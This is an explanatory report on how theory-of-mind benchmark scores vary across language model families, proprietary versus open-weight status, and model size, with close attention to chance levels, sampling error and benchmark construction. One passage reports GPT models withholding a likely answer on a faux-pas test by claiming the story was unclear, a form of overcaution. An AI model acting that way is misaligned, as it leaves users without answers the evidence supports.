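# How theory-of-mind accuracy varies across language model families and sizes

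## What do theory-of-mind batteries ask, and how are they scored?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. For example, you use it when you see a neighbour rattling a locked door and patting her pockets, and conclude that she wants to get in and thinks she has her key. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article about chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists have since devised more than two hundred ways to measure the ability in young children.

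Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Researchers now give them tests modelled on those for children, in which short stories are followed by questions about what the characters feel, want, intend, see, know or believe. A battery combines many such tasks to cover several kinds of mental state. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes a field still divided over whether a model that passes has the ability or only imitates it. Models can be compared without settling that dispute, but the comparison depends on which questions they answered and what score guessing would have produced.

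### The false-belief task and its control

The most widely used item is the false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change, followed by a question about what that character believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the design in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

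The correct answer is the basket. To reach it, a reader has to note where Sally last saw the marble, notice that she neither saw the move nor heard about it, and predict where she will look based on her outdated information. A reader who skips these steps and reports where the marble is now will answer "the box".

The true-belief control is the same story, except that Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so she correctly believes it is in the box and will look there. The control is needed because the Sally story is so well known that a respondent could learn to name the original container whatever happens in between. That respondent would pass every false-belief story and fail every control. A respondent who always names the marble's real location would pass the controls and fail the false-belief stories. Getting both versions right consistently requires keeping track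 of what Sally saw.

Test designers can also ask about one person's belief about another's belief. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's "order" as the number of mental states a reader must attribute to answer it. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order, because it concerns Anne's belief about Sally's belief. The answers can differ. If Sally watches through the window, unnoticed, while Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket.

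### Why one kind of test was not enough

For decades, psychologists relied heavily on this single design. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) searched the literature from 1983 to 2019 for *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*. They found 830 studies that had tested children under six, using 220 distinct measures. Of these studies, 75.5% tested the understanding of beliefs, 4.3% tested intentions, and 3.6% tested sarcasm, white lies and similar speech.

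That concentration is a problem because evidence from children suggests that a false-belief score cannot stand in for the rest. Children develop these abilities years apart, so it is hard to treat them as one. In the studies that Beaudoin and colleagues cite, children typically pass false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five. Some studies find that they appreciate other people's desires at around 18 months, though researchers dispute the methods used in such early tests. Children's grasp of second-order beliefs improves between five and six, and their understanding of sarcasm, white lies and social blunders keeps improving through adolescence. The review also criticises measures with only one or two questions.

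A battery tests a wider range of skills than a single task, but it may still have few questions. *Psychometric Properties of the Theory of Mind Task Battery (French Version)* describes a typical battery for children, with 9 tasks and 15 questions that range from recognising a sad face to second-order false belief. It tests several skills with only one question each. A study of many children can partly make up for this by combining their answers, but a language model is a single test-taker, so the precision of its score depends almost entirely on the number of questions.

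Beaudoin and colleagues sorted the measures they found into a scheme they named Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). It has seven categories, divided into 39 narrower abilities, such as recognising hidden emotions. The table gives an invented example for each category.

| ATOMS category | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mia unwraps a jumper she finds hideous, smiles and thanks her aunt. How does she really feel? | Disappointed |
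| Desires | Tom hates olives and his guest loves them. Which pizza should he order for the guest? | The one with olives |
| Intentions | Ben stretches for a jar on a high shelf, misses it and drags a chair over. What is he trying to do? | Reach the jar |
| Percepts | A card lies flat between Ana and Luis, who sit facing each other. Ana sees a 6. What does Luis see? | A 9 |
| Knowledge | Nora was out of the room when the teacher announced the exam date. Does she know it? | No |
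| Beliefs | Jun fills an empty biscuit tin with thread. What will his sister expect to find in it? | Biscuits |
| Non-literal communication | Rain ruins the picnic and Eva says, "Lovely weather." What does she mean? | The weather is awful |

The knowledge category covers knowledge links, the connections between what someone has seen, heard or attended to and what that person can know. Language models have failed badly on some knowledge and percept questions, even though both kinds look easy.

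Some measures involve several kinds of mental state, and Beaudoin and colleagues put each one in the category where it seemed to fit best. In one task in their inventory, a character is happy to see a can of her favourite drink, not knowing that someone has swapped the contents. The task involves an emotion, a desire and a false belief, and they placed it under beliefs.

### ToMBench

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the battery with the most detailed published results by ability. It groups its 2,860 multiple-choice questions both by psychological task and by ATOMS ability.

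The benchmark builds on eight tasks that psychologists already used. The largest is the false-belief task, with 600 questions. In the faux-pas recognition test (560), the reader has to spot a remark that offends someone unintentionally. The "strange stories" (407) involve lies, jokes, pretence and sarcasm. In the unexpected outcome test (300), the reader has to explain why a character's emotion does not fit the situation. In the scalar implicature task (200), the reader has to judge what a listener can infer from words like "some" or "almost all" when the speaker has checked only part of the evidence. The remaining tasks cover ambiguous social scenes (200), hints (103) and persuasion (100).

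These eight tasks yield 2,470 questions but cover only 19 abilities. The researchers therefore wrote another 390 questions for 12 abilities the tasks missed, bringing the total to 31 abilities. They left out the percept category because it requires visual cues, and they also left out a few abilities that mix several skills.

Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote every story themselves after training by psychologists, taking ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Zhihu. They avoided published test material because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Each question has one correct option and one or more plausible wrong ones. A second author answered each question and discussed any disagreement with its writer, and a third author joined them if they could not settle it. Final agreement was 99.4%. The researchers translated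 the Chinese originals into English with OpenAI's GPT-4, withholding the correct answers, and then checked the translations by hand.

In one of the false-belief stories, Li Lei and Han Meimei find a sweatshirt in a cabinet. Han Meimei leaves, and Li Lei moves the sweatshirt to a handbag. One question is where the sweatshirt is now, and another is where Li Lei thinks Han Meimei will look for it when she returns. Both count towards the score for the belief category, although the first can be answered without considering anyone's mind.

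Chen, Wu and colleagues tested 10 models. For comparison, they recruited 20 graduate students, all native Chinese speakers, who together completed the Chinese version without practice examples. The students' accuracy, which serves as the human baseline, averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks and 86.1% across the six ATOMS categories. The researchers compared the English results with the same baseline, citing an earlier study that found no significant difference between native English and native Chinese speakers on such tasks.

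The human baseline comes from a small, narrow sample of twenty students at one educational level, and their scores vary a good deal by the ability tested. They scored 100% on identity false beliefs, where something looks like what it is not. They scored 65% on knowledge–attention links, which assume that people take more interest in things that are new to them. Since educated readers disagree with the official answer that often, a model's "error" on the same questions may be a reasonable reading of the story, and the human baseline is a better standard there than 100%.

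### CogToM

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and broader battery, with 46 tasks and 8,513 four-option questions in Chinese and English. Nine of the tasks deal with emotions, five with desires, seven with intentions, two with percepts, five with knowledge, six with beliefs and seven with non-literal communication. The remaining five span more than one category. Tong and colleagues restored the percept category by describing visual scenes in words. In one item, a die with pictures on its faces stands on a table, and the reader must work out which picture a person on the far side can see.

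The next table gives the number of questions per category. The CogToM figures are sums of the counts that Tong and colleagues list for each ability, so questions in the five mixed tasks are counted under the categories they test.

| Category | ToMBench | CogToM |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 420 | 1,490 |
| Desires | 180 | 944 |
| Intentions | 340 | 1,303 |
| Percepts | none | 734 |
| Knowledge | 290 | 1,093 |
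| Beliefs | 882 | 2,071 |
| Non-literal communication | 748 | 878 |
| Total | 2,860 | 8,513 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generated most of CogToM from human-written examples. The team adapted or designed each task and wrote 5 to 10 sample sets for it, each with one scene and one to five questions. They used these samples to prompt GPT-5.1 for more, until each task had 75 to 150 sets in Chinese. Two team members reviewed the output and requested a new batch if the quality was poor. Two students, from a group of 42 graduate students in philosophy and artificial intelligence, then independently answered each question. If their answers conflicted with GPT-5.1's, or a student reported a fault, another expert consulted them and revised or discarded the item. After duplicates were removed, 54 to 130 sets remained per task. The team translated these into English with Baidu's translation software and checked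 the result by hand.

GPT-5.1 could not generate two of the tasks on its own. For scalar implicature, it wrote usable stories but could not produce sensible numbers, so people had to set them. For spatial construction, in which the reader rearranges a scene as someone else would see it, GPT-5.1 could not reproduce the structure of the examples at all. The team instead used five templates and swapped the objects in them, so the 300 questions in that task are much less varied than a reader might expect from a set that size.

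Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1's answers as the draft answer key, and GPT-5.1 is also one of the 22 models they tested. People changed the draft answers only after a disagreement or a complaint. That could favour GPT-5.1 on borderline questions, though the human checks limit the effect.

CogToM has no human baseline comparable to ToMBench's. Instead, Tong and colleagues report how often a question's two annotators chose the same answer before any revision. On the "yummy-yucky" task, which asks about a companion's food preferences, the annotators agreed on every question. On the "synesthetic fallacy" task, in which a character who lacks one of the senses misjudges an object, they agreed on about 71% of questions, and the final reviewer found defects in about 28%. This agreement shows how clear the questions were, but not how a person would score on the finished test.

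Tasks with the same name can differ between the two batteries. Both include an "unexpected outcome" task. In ToMBench, the task mainly covers emotions that do not fit a situation, while Tong and colleagues rebuilt it as an extension of the false-belief stories and class it under beliefs. Both batteries also have a persuasion task under desires, but they assign it to different abilities within that category. A model's belief scores on the two batteries therefore measure related but not identical things.

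### Accuracy and chance level

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, but the two teams made different choices in measuring it.

Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position, such as the one labelled A. For CogToM, Tong and colleagues put each question to each model five times and averaged the results. Four of the runs rotated the options so that the correct answer took each position once, and the fifth used a random order. A model that always picks A gets exactly one of the four rotations right, the same score expected from random guessing. For ToMBench, Chen, Wu and colleagues also used five random orders, but they took the model's most frequent choice as its answer. They used a single order for the two GPT-4 versions because pilot runs had shown little variation. A model that chooses the right option in three orders out of five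 earns 0.6 of a point in CogToM and a full point in ToMBench.

Batteries also differ in how they average scores. In ToMBench, a category score is the plain mean of its ability scores, regardless of how many questions each ability has. Faux pas makes up 560 of the 748 questions on non-literal communication but only a sixth of the category's score.

Any accuracy figure has to be read against the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With four options it is 25%, and with two options it is 50%. Every CogToM question has four options, so its chance level is 25% throughout. ToMBench mixes formats. In its example of a faux-pas story, a girl makes a tactless remark to a classmate about his entry in a writing competition, and four questions follow:

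- Does anyone say something inappropriate? (two options)
- Which sentence is inappropriate? (four options)
- Who won the competition? (four options)
- Did the speaker know how much the classmate wanted to win? (two options)

Guessing would score an average of (50 + 25 + 25 + 50) / 4 = 37.5%. Someone who assumed that chance was 25% would wrongly credit a model scoring 38% with some skill. The published examples of ToMBench's stories about lies and jokes pair one yes-or-no question with one four-option question, so guessing would also average 37.5% there. Guessing therefore scores higher on non-literal communication than on knowledge, where nearly all the examples have four options.

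One way to put such scores on a common scale is to compute (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the model has covered. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.47 when chance is 25% and 0.36 when chance is 37.5%.

A model can score below chance. If it always reports where an object really is, it will score close to zero on false-belief questions. A score far below chance therefore suggests a consistent wrong rule, while a score near chance is what a model with no useful rule would get. A score above the 25% chance level doesn't prove that a model considered what any character thinks. If the story mentions only three of the four places listed as answer choices, a model that rules out the fourth and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

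Chen, Wu and colleagues also score whole stories, giving credit only if a model answers every question about a story correctly. This makes a model much less likely to earn credit by guessing. The chance of guessing all four faux-pas questions correctly is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or about 1.6%.

### Sampling error

The questions in a battery are a sample of those its makers might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the 95% confidence interval, which for accuracy *p* on *n* questions extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. For a model that gets 10 out of 20 questions right, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/20) = 0.219, so its underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

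Six of ToMBench's 31 abilities have 20 questions each, and Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that so few may not test an ability adequately. The table shows how the margin shrinks as the number of questions grows.

| Questions | Where this number occurs | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Six ToMBench abilities, including emotion regulation | ±22 points |
| 30 | Knowledge–pretend play links in ToMBench | ±18 points |
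| 85 | The smallest CogToM ability, emotions based on memory | ±11 points |
| 200 | Second-order beliefs in ToMBench | ±7 points |
| 882 | All ToMBench belief questions | ±3 points |
| 2,860 | All of ToMBench | ±2 points |
| 8,513 | All of CogToM | ±1 point |

When an ability is tested with 20 questions, a 15-point gap between two models is a difference of three questions. A model that guesses at random on 20 four-option questions has about a one in ten chance of getting at least eight right, a score of 40%. The margin-of-error formula is also unreliable for extreme scores. It gives a margin of zero for a model that gets none of 20 right, although an exact calculation shows that this result is compatible with an underlying accuracy of up to 17%.

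Even these margins are somewhat too narrow. They are calculated as if the questions were independent, but the 2,470 questions in ToMBench's eight tasks come from only 934 stories, and a model that misreads a story may miss several questions. Asking the same question five times with the options reordered reduces the effect of answer position but adds no new questions. Abilities with few questions also widen the margins of category scores. ToMBench's 290 knowledge questions would give a margin of about 6 points if each counted equally, but the margin is closer to 8 because the ability with 20 questions counts as much as the one with 200.

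### The kinds of model

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. A generation is a numbered release within a family, such as Qwen2.5 or Qwen3. Researchers measure a model's size by its parameter count, the number of learned values it contains. An open-weight model is one whose parameters other people can download and run. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's service, and the developer usually doesn't disclose its size or training data. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. A reasoning model is trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers.

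The names of open-weight models often include most of this information. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct belongs to the Qwen family and the 2.5 generation, has about 72 billion parameters, and is instruction-tuned. Some names include a second number, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters in total but uses only about 22 billion of them to process each token. The "size" of a model like this can mean either number.

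Four of the 10 models in ToMBench are proprietary, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The six open-weight models range from 6 billion parameters to several times that number. CogToM covers 22 models, including six proprietary ones, and the newest date from late 2025. Eight of the 22 belong to the Qwen family, including four successive generations with about 7 billion parameters each, which allow comparison across generations at roughly the same size. CogToM also includes two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Qwen2.5, which allow comparison across sizes within a generation. Neither battery includes both a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

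The two teams also prompted the models differently. Tong and colleagues asked only for the letter of the chosen option. Chen, Wu and colleagues ran every model that way and then again with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. This prompting can be used with any model that follows instructions, whereas a reasoning model has learned in training to reason before it answers.

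## Do proprietary models score higher than open-weight ones?

In early 2024, GPT-4 scored far higher on ToMBench than any open-weight model in the comparison, but OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, also proprietary, was barely ahead. The table gives Chen, Wu and colleagues' results when the models chose an option without first reasoning step by step. Each figure is the mean of a model's six category scores. The four digits after an OpenAI model's name are a date in 2023, so GPT-4-0613 is the version from 13 June.

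| Model | Developer | Access | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | – | 86.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4-1106 | OpenAI | Proprietary | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | Proprietary | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | OpenAI | Proprietary | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | OpenAI | Proprietary | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | Open-weight | 57.3% | 54.8% |
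| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral AI | Open-weight | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | Open-weight | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | Baichuan | Open-weight | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | Meta | Open-weight | 40.4% | 45.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | Open-weight | 46.8% | 37.3% |

Averaged over the two languages, the GPT-4 versions scored 71% and 74%, both GPT-3.5 versions scored about 58%, and Qwen-14B, the best open-weight model, scored about 56%. In Chinese, Qwen-14B scored slightly higher than the later GPT-3.5 version. Proprietary status explains little of this pattern, since the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (13 to 16 points) was much larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and Qwen-14B (about 2 points).

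The open-weight models in this comparison were also fairly small. The largest, Mixtral-8x7B, has about 47 billion parameters in total, and Chen, Wu and colleagues did not include the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 that Meta had released in 2023. GPT-4's lead over the best open-weight model available may therefore have been smaller than its lead over the ones they tested.

### Does the language of the test change the ranking?

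Chen, Wu and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction, to compare models' scores in Chinese and English. The test gave *p* = 0.016 for the results by ability and *p* = 0.019 for the results by task, so chance alone would rarely produce differences this consistent. The average over all ten models was 55.3% in Chinese and 54.4% in English, but there were much larger differences within individual models. These ran in opposite directions for different models, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

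All three models from Chinese developers did better in Chinese, ChatGLM3-6B by 9.5 points and Qwen-14B and Baichuan2-13B by 2 to 3. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B did better in English, each by more than 5 points. The top of the ranking hardly changes with language. GPT-4 comes first in both, with GPT-3.5 and Qwen-14B behind it. The order changes more lower down. LLaMA2-13B is last of the ten models in Chinese, but in English it clearly beats ChatGLM3-6B and narrowly beats Baichuan2-13B.

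GPT-4-0613 scored 7.4 points lower on the English questions than on the Chinese originals, even though it had produced the English translation itself.

The test language matters less for newer models. On CogToM, Tong and colleagues found that most of their 22 models had nearly identical averages in Chinese and English. Most of the recent models did slightly better in Chinese, while the older Llama 2 and Mistral models did slightly better in English.

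### GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B compared with people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared a larger LLaMA2 model, LLaMA2-70B, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on five tests. The researchers gave each model each test in 15 separate chats and compared the results with those of 250 people, about 50 per test. Both the models and the people wrote their answers freely instead of choosing from options.

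| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Hinting | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Strange stories | Above people | No significant difference | Below people |
| Faux pas | Below people | Far below people | Above people |

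Fifteen chats with one model are more like one person taking a test fifteen times than like fifteen people taking it once, and each test had only 7 to 16 items. Because the models might have memorised published items, Strachan and colleagues also wrote new ones for the four tests whose originals were already public. The new items did not change the overall pattern of results, and LLaMA2-70B scored higher on the new hinting items than on the published ones.

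The faux pas test produced an odd result, because LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, beat everyone. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The score depends on the answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is "no", as it is for every story in the test. LLaMA2-70B scored 100% in 14 of its 15 runs. The GPT models usually recognised that the remark would hurt, but then replied that the story did not make clear what the speaker knew.

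Strachan and colleagues suspected that the GPT models could work out the likeliest answer but avoided giving it, so they asked the models whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, and GPT-3.5 improved greatly. However, the expected answer was still always "didn't know", so a model that always gave that answer would also have got full marks. A false-belief test without a true-belief control has the same weakness.

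The researchers built the missing control from six new stories, each in three versions. In the faux pas version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact. In the knowledge-implied version, it suggested that the speaker did know, and in the neutral version it suggested neither. The researchers tested the three models and 900 new human participants on these stories. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all chose "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge and "didn't know" more often when it implied ignorance. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, but its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not differ significantly.

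Answers to another question in the same experiment suggest a second bias. When asked whether someone had said something they shouldn't have, LLaMA2-70B said yes for every version. People said yes for 19% of the neutral stories and 30% of those that implied knowledge, and GPT-4's figures were similar (15% and 28%).

LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score is therefore what we would expect from a model that leans towards "someone gave offence and didn't know", whether or not it understood the story. The experiment doesn't prove that it ignored evidence of knowledge altogether, because the Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.56, fairly close to 1, the value at which the data favour neither a difference nor its absence. But the original test gives no reason to think that LLaMA2-70B understood faux pas better than people or GPT-4.

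GPT-4's low score, by contrast, understated its ability. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the score came from training meant to stop the model from making claims without evidence. Such caution lowers a model's score much less on a multiple-choice test with no "unclear" option. On ToMBench's non-literal communication questions, most of which concern faux pas, GPT-4-1106 scored 84.0% in English and LLaMA2-13B scored 54.3%. This LLaMA2 model is smaller than the one Strachan and colleagues tested, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but which family scores higher on faux pas may depend on whether the test allows a model to abstain.

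### How far the gap has narrowed

By 2025 the best open-weight models had nearly caught up with proprietary ones on ToMBench. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on it in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. OpenAI's o3 scored 81.8% and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 80.1%. The best proprietary model's lead was less than 2 points, down from 20 in English and 17 in Chinese in the 2024 results. Differences in prompts and averaging between the two studies could explain a few points of that drop but are unlikely to explain 15.

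The size of the gap depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both came out in April 2025. Qwen3-32B scored 77.5% with its reasoning mode on, 4 points below o3. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 67.4% without reasoning, 14 points below o3. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 76.3%, about 3 points below GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released seven months earlier.

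Gong and colleagues also tested models on HiToM and ToMATO. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, and ToMATO is based on conversations between role-playing models. Proprietary models led by more on both tests. However, DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4% on HiToM, well ahead of GPT-4o (60.7%) and o4-mini (54.7%), and only o3 did better.

The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* compares newer models on 174 of the 870 scenarios in FANToM, a test built from conversations that people leave and rejoin, so that some participants miss what others said. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every theory-of-mind question about it correctly. Humans scored 87.5 on this measure, and GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. Among the newer models, the proprietary GPT-5.5 scored 67.4. The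 open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60, as did two other proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 therefore led DeepSeek V4 Pro by less than 7.4 points, and with 174 scenarios, the margin of error on each model's score is about 7 points.

| Test | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench in English, early 2024 | GPT-4-1106, 74.8% | Qwen-14B, 54.8% | 20.0 |
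| ToMBench, Gong and colleagues | o3, 81.8% | DeepSeek-R1, 80.1% | 1.7 |
| ToMATO, Gong and colleagues | GPT-4o, 82.2% | DeepSeek-V3, 78.2% | 4.0 |
| HiToM, Gong and colleagues | o3, 74.7% | DeepSeek-V3, 69.4% | 5.3 |

On CogToM, the gap had closed by the end of 2025. Tong and colleagues report that the open-weight Qwen3-235B matched or exceeded GPT-5.1, although Alibaba had released it months earlier. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max both averaged above 80%, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 had scored between 45% and 55%. The team also tested two other recent open-weight families, DeepSeek and Kimi, and xAI's proprietary Grok 4 Fast. It published the models' totals in charts without a table of values, so the team's written comparison of Qwen and OpenAI is the clearest available.

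A tie on CogToM's total score is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems, because nearly every model gets many of the questions right and many others wrong. Those questions can't separate the best model from the second best. Tong and colleagues found that on the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks already covered, average accuracy on individual questions clusters between 90% and 100%. On HiToM and the strict FANToM measure, where the leading models have more room to differ, proprietary models score highest, though not by much. Their remaining advantage is likely to be small but larger than the CogToM total suggests.

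### Does CogToM favour GPT-5.1?

GPT-5.1 helped draft CogToM, which could raise its score in two ways. If the team discarded questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly, those questions no longer count against it, while no such filter removed the questions that Qwen or DeepSeek would have got wrong. Where annotators were split, they may also have favored GPT-5.1's draft answer because it was already there.

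Tong and colleagues published figures that put a rough upper limit on the first effect. For most tasks, they give the share of questions in which the final reviewer found a real fault, either in the question or in GPT-5.1's answer. These shares average about 6%, weighted by the number of questions. In the worst case, every fault was a mistake by GPT-5.1 and the team discarded all of those questions, so a model that would have scored 78% on the full set would score 78 / 0.94 = 83%, a gain of 5 points. The true gain is probably much smaller, because the team repaired some of the questions, some of the faults were in the wording, and other models would have failed on some of the same questions.

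The second effect is harder to limit. In the stories about second-order false beliefs, both annotators chose GPT-5.1's draft answer for 70% of the questions, and at least one did not choose it for the other 30%. The final reviewer found a fault in only 11% of the questions, so the draft answer was kept for at least 19% even though an annotator had not chosen it. Those answers may well all be right, since these stories are easy to misread, but another model that read the story as the annotator did would be marked wrong.

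Both effects would raise GPT-5.1's score relative to other models, so neither can explain why Qwen3-235B matched it. They could even hide a lead by an open-weight model. One way to check is to compare GPT-5.1's standing on the generated tasks with its standing on the scalar implicature and spatial construction tasks, where people had to supply the numbers or the templates.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem as CogToM. It reused 895 ToMBench stories for a test in which models list and classify what each character believes. The researchers compared candidate models' answers with human annotations of 21 other stories, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on the results, and used it to produce the reference answers for all 895. Scores therefore measure agreement with Claude, and related models that make the same mistakes would benefit.

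### What a family comparison cannot isolate

Even a fair test cannot show why one family beats another. The models may differ in size, training data, training method and the hidden instructions the developer adds, and developers of proprietary models disclose little of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of 56 benchmarks, lists parameter counts for open models such as DeepSeek V3 (685 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion), but none for closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. GPT-4 may have beaten Qwen-14B on ToMBench because it was much larger, because OpenAI trained it better, or for both reasons, and the scores are consistent with all three explanations.

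Open weights reveal a model's size but not its training data. Alibaba and Meta have not published the full training data for Qwen or Llama, so outsiders cannot properly check these models for contamination, just as they cannot with proprietary models.

The same proprietary name can also cover models that behave quite differently. Between June and November 2023, GPT-4's English score on ToMBench rose by 7.5 points while its Chinese score fell by 2.1. That English gain is larger than the proprietary lead in any of Gong and colleagues' tests. The GPT models were closed and kept changing, which makes results hard to reproduce. This is partly why Strachan and colleagues also tested LLaMA2, whose weights anyone can still download.

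"Proprietary" and "open-weight" describe how a developer released a model, so one family can include both kinds. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B but not those of Qwen3-Max, so the Qwen family appears on both sides of the CogToM comparison. A developer may well keep its largest or newest model private, so differences in size or age could explain part of any gap in scores. Comparing two sizes of the same open-weight generation avoids much of this problem, because the developer is the same, the parameter counts are public and the training is usually similar.

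## Does a larger model score higher?

Larger models usually outscore smaller ones from the same family and generation, but how much they gain depends on the test. The best evidence comes from stories about beliefs, where part of the gain seems to come from a learned association with the verb "thinks". This association also makes larger models worse at the true-belief controls.

### Pairs from one generation

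On CogToM, Tong and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B scored higher than Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B. The scores appear only in charts, so the exact differences are not known.

Gong and colleagues report scores for Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters. The scores below are with reasoning mode off, and the last column shows the gap with it on.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gap (points) | Gap with reasoning on |
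|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 75.4% | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 73.2% | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| HiToM | 55.8% | 58.6% | 2.8 | 19.9 |

The larger model scores higher in all six comparisons. Its 8-point lead on ToMBench is well outside the sampling error for 2,860 questions, but its 2.8-point lead on HiToM is much less certain. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Qwen3-32B scored 52.5% on HiToM without reasoning, so its two HiToM results differ by more than 2.8 points.

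Chen, Wu and colleagues report an apparent exception. They write that Mixtral-8x7B does not outperform Mistral-7B on ToMBench, although it does better on other kinds of problems. They take this as a sign that theory of mind is unusual. Mixtral is the larger model, though it uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token.

The paper's tables only partly support the statement. In Chinese, Mixtral led Mistral-7B by 6.7 points averaged over the six categories and by 7.6 averaged over the eight tasks. In English, it led by 1.8 points over the tasks but trailed by 0.5 over the categories. That deficit comes from 40 questions on a single ability, judging whether someone can know about a thing they can't see or hear. Mistral-7B scored 85% on those questions in English and Mixtral scored 32.5%. If Mixtral had matched Mistral-7B on them, it would have led by about 1.7 points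 over the English categories.

### False beliefs in 41 open-weight models

Two models can score differently for reasons other than size, such as a lucky training run, so it helps to compare many. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, including both base and instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

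The team used 192 passages, covering 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, written for a 2023 study of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one scenario, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the".

Half of the versions are false-belief stories like this one, and the other half are true-belief controls. Half of each kind end with a verb of belief, and half end with an action, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". The location mentioned first and the location mentioned last also vary, and every passage mentions both locations twice. Favouring the first, the latest or the most frequent location therefore doesn't raise a model's score.

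Trott and colleagues did not ask the models to pick an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations:

log odds = ln P(original location) − ln P(new location)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10% after the false-belief story, the log odds are ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10. The positive sign means the model favours "garage", which is correct. In the control, where David watched Marta move the wine, the same model might give "garage" 20% and "fridge" 10%. The log odds are then ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, so the model still favours "garage", which is now wrong.

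This imaginary model has an accuracy of one out of two, which is chance because only two words count. But its log odds fell when David saw the move, so his knowledge affected its probabilities. Trott and colleagues call this sensitivity to the character's knowledge state, and they tested for it separately from accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
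| Mean of the 41 models | 56.4% | 0.13 |
| Best model | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| People | 82.7% | 0.65 |

The human figure comes from 613 people who each completed one passage. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to the character's knowledge, and all 14 shifted in the right direction.

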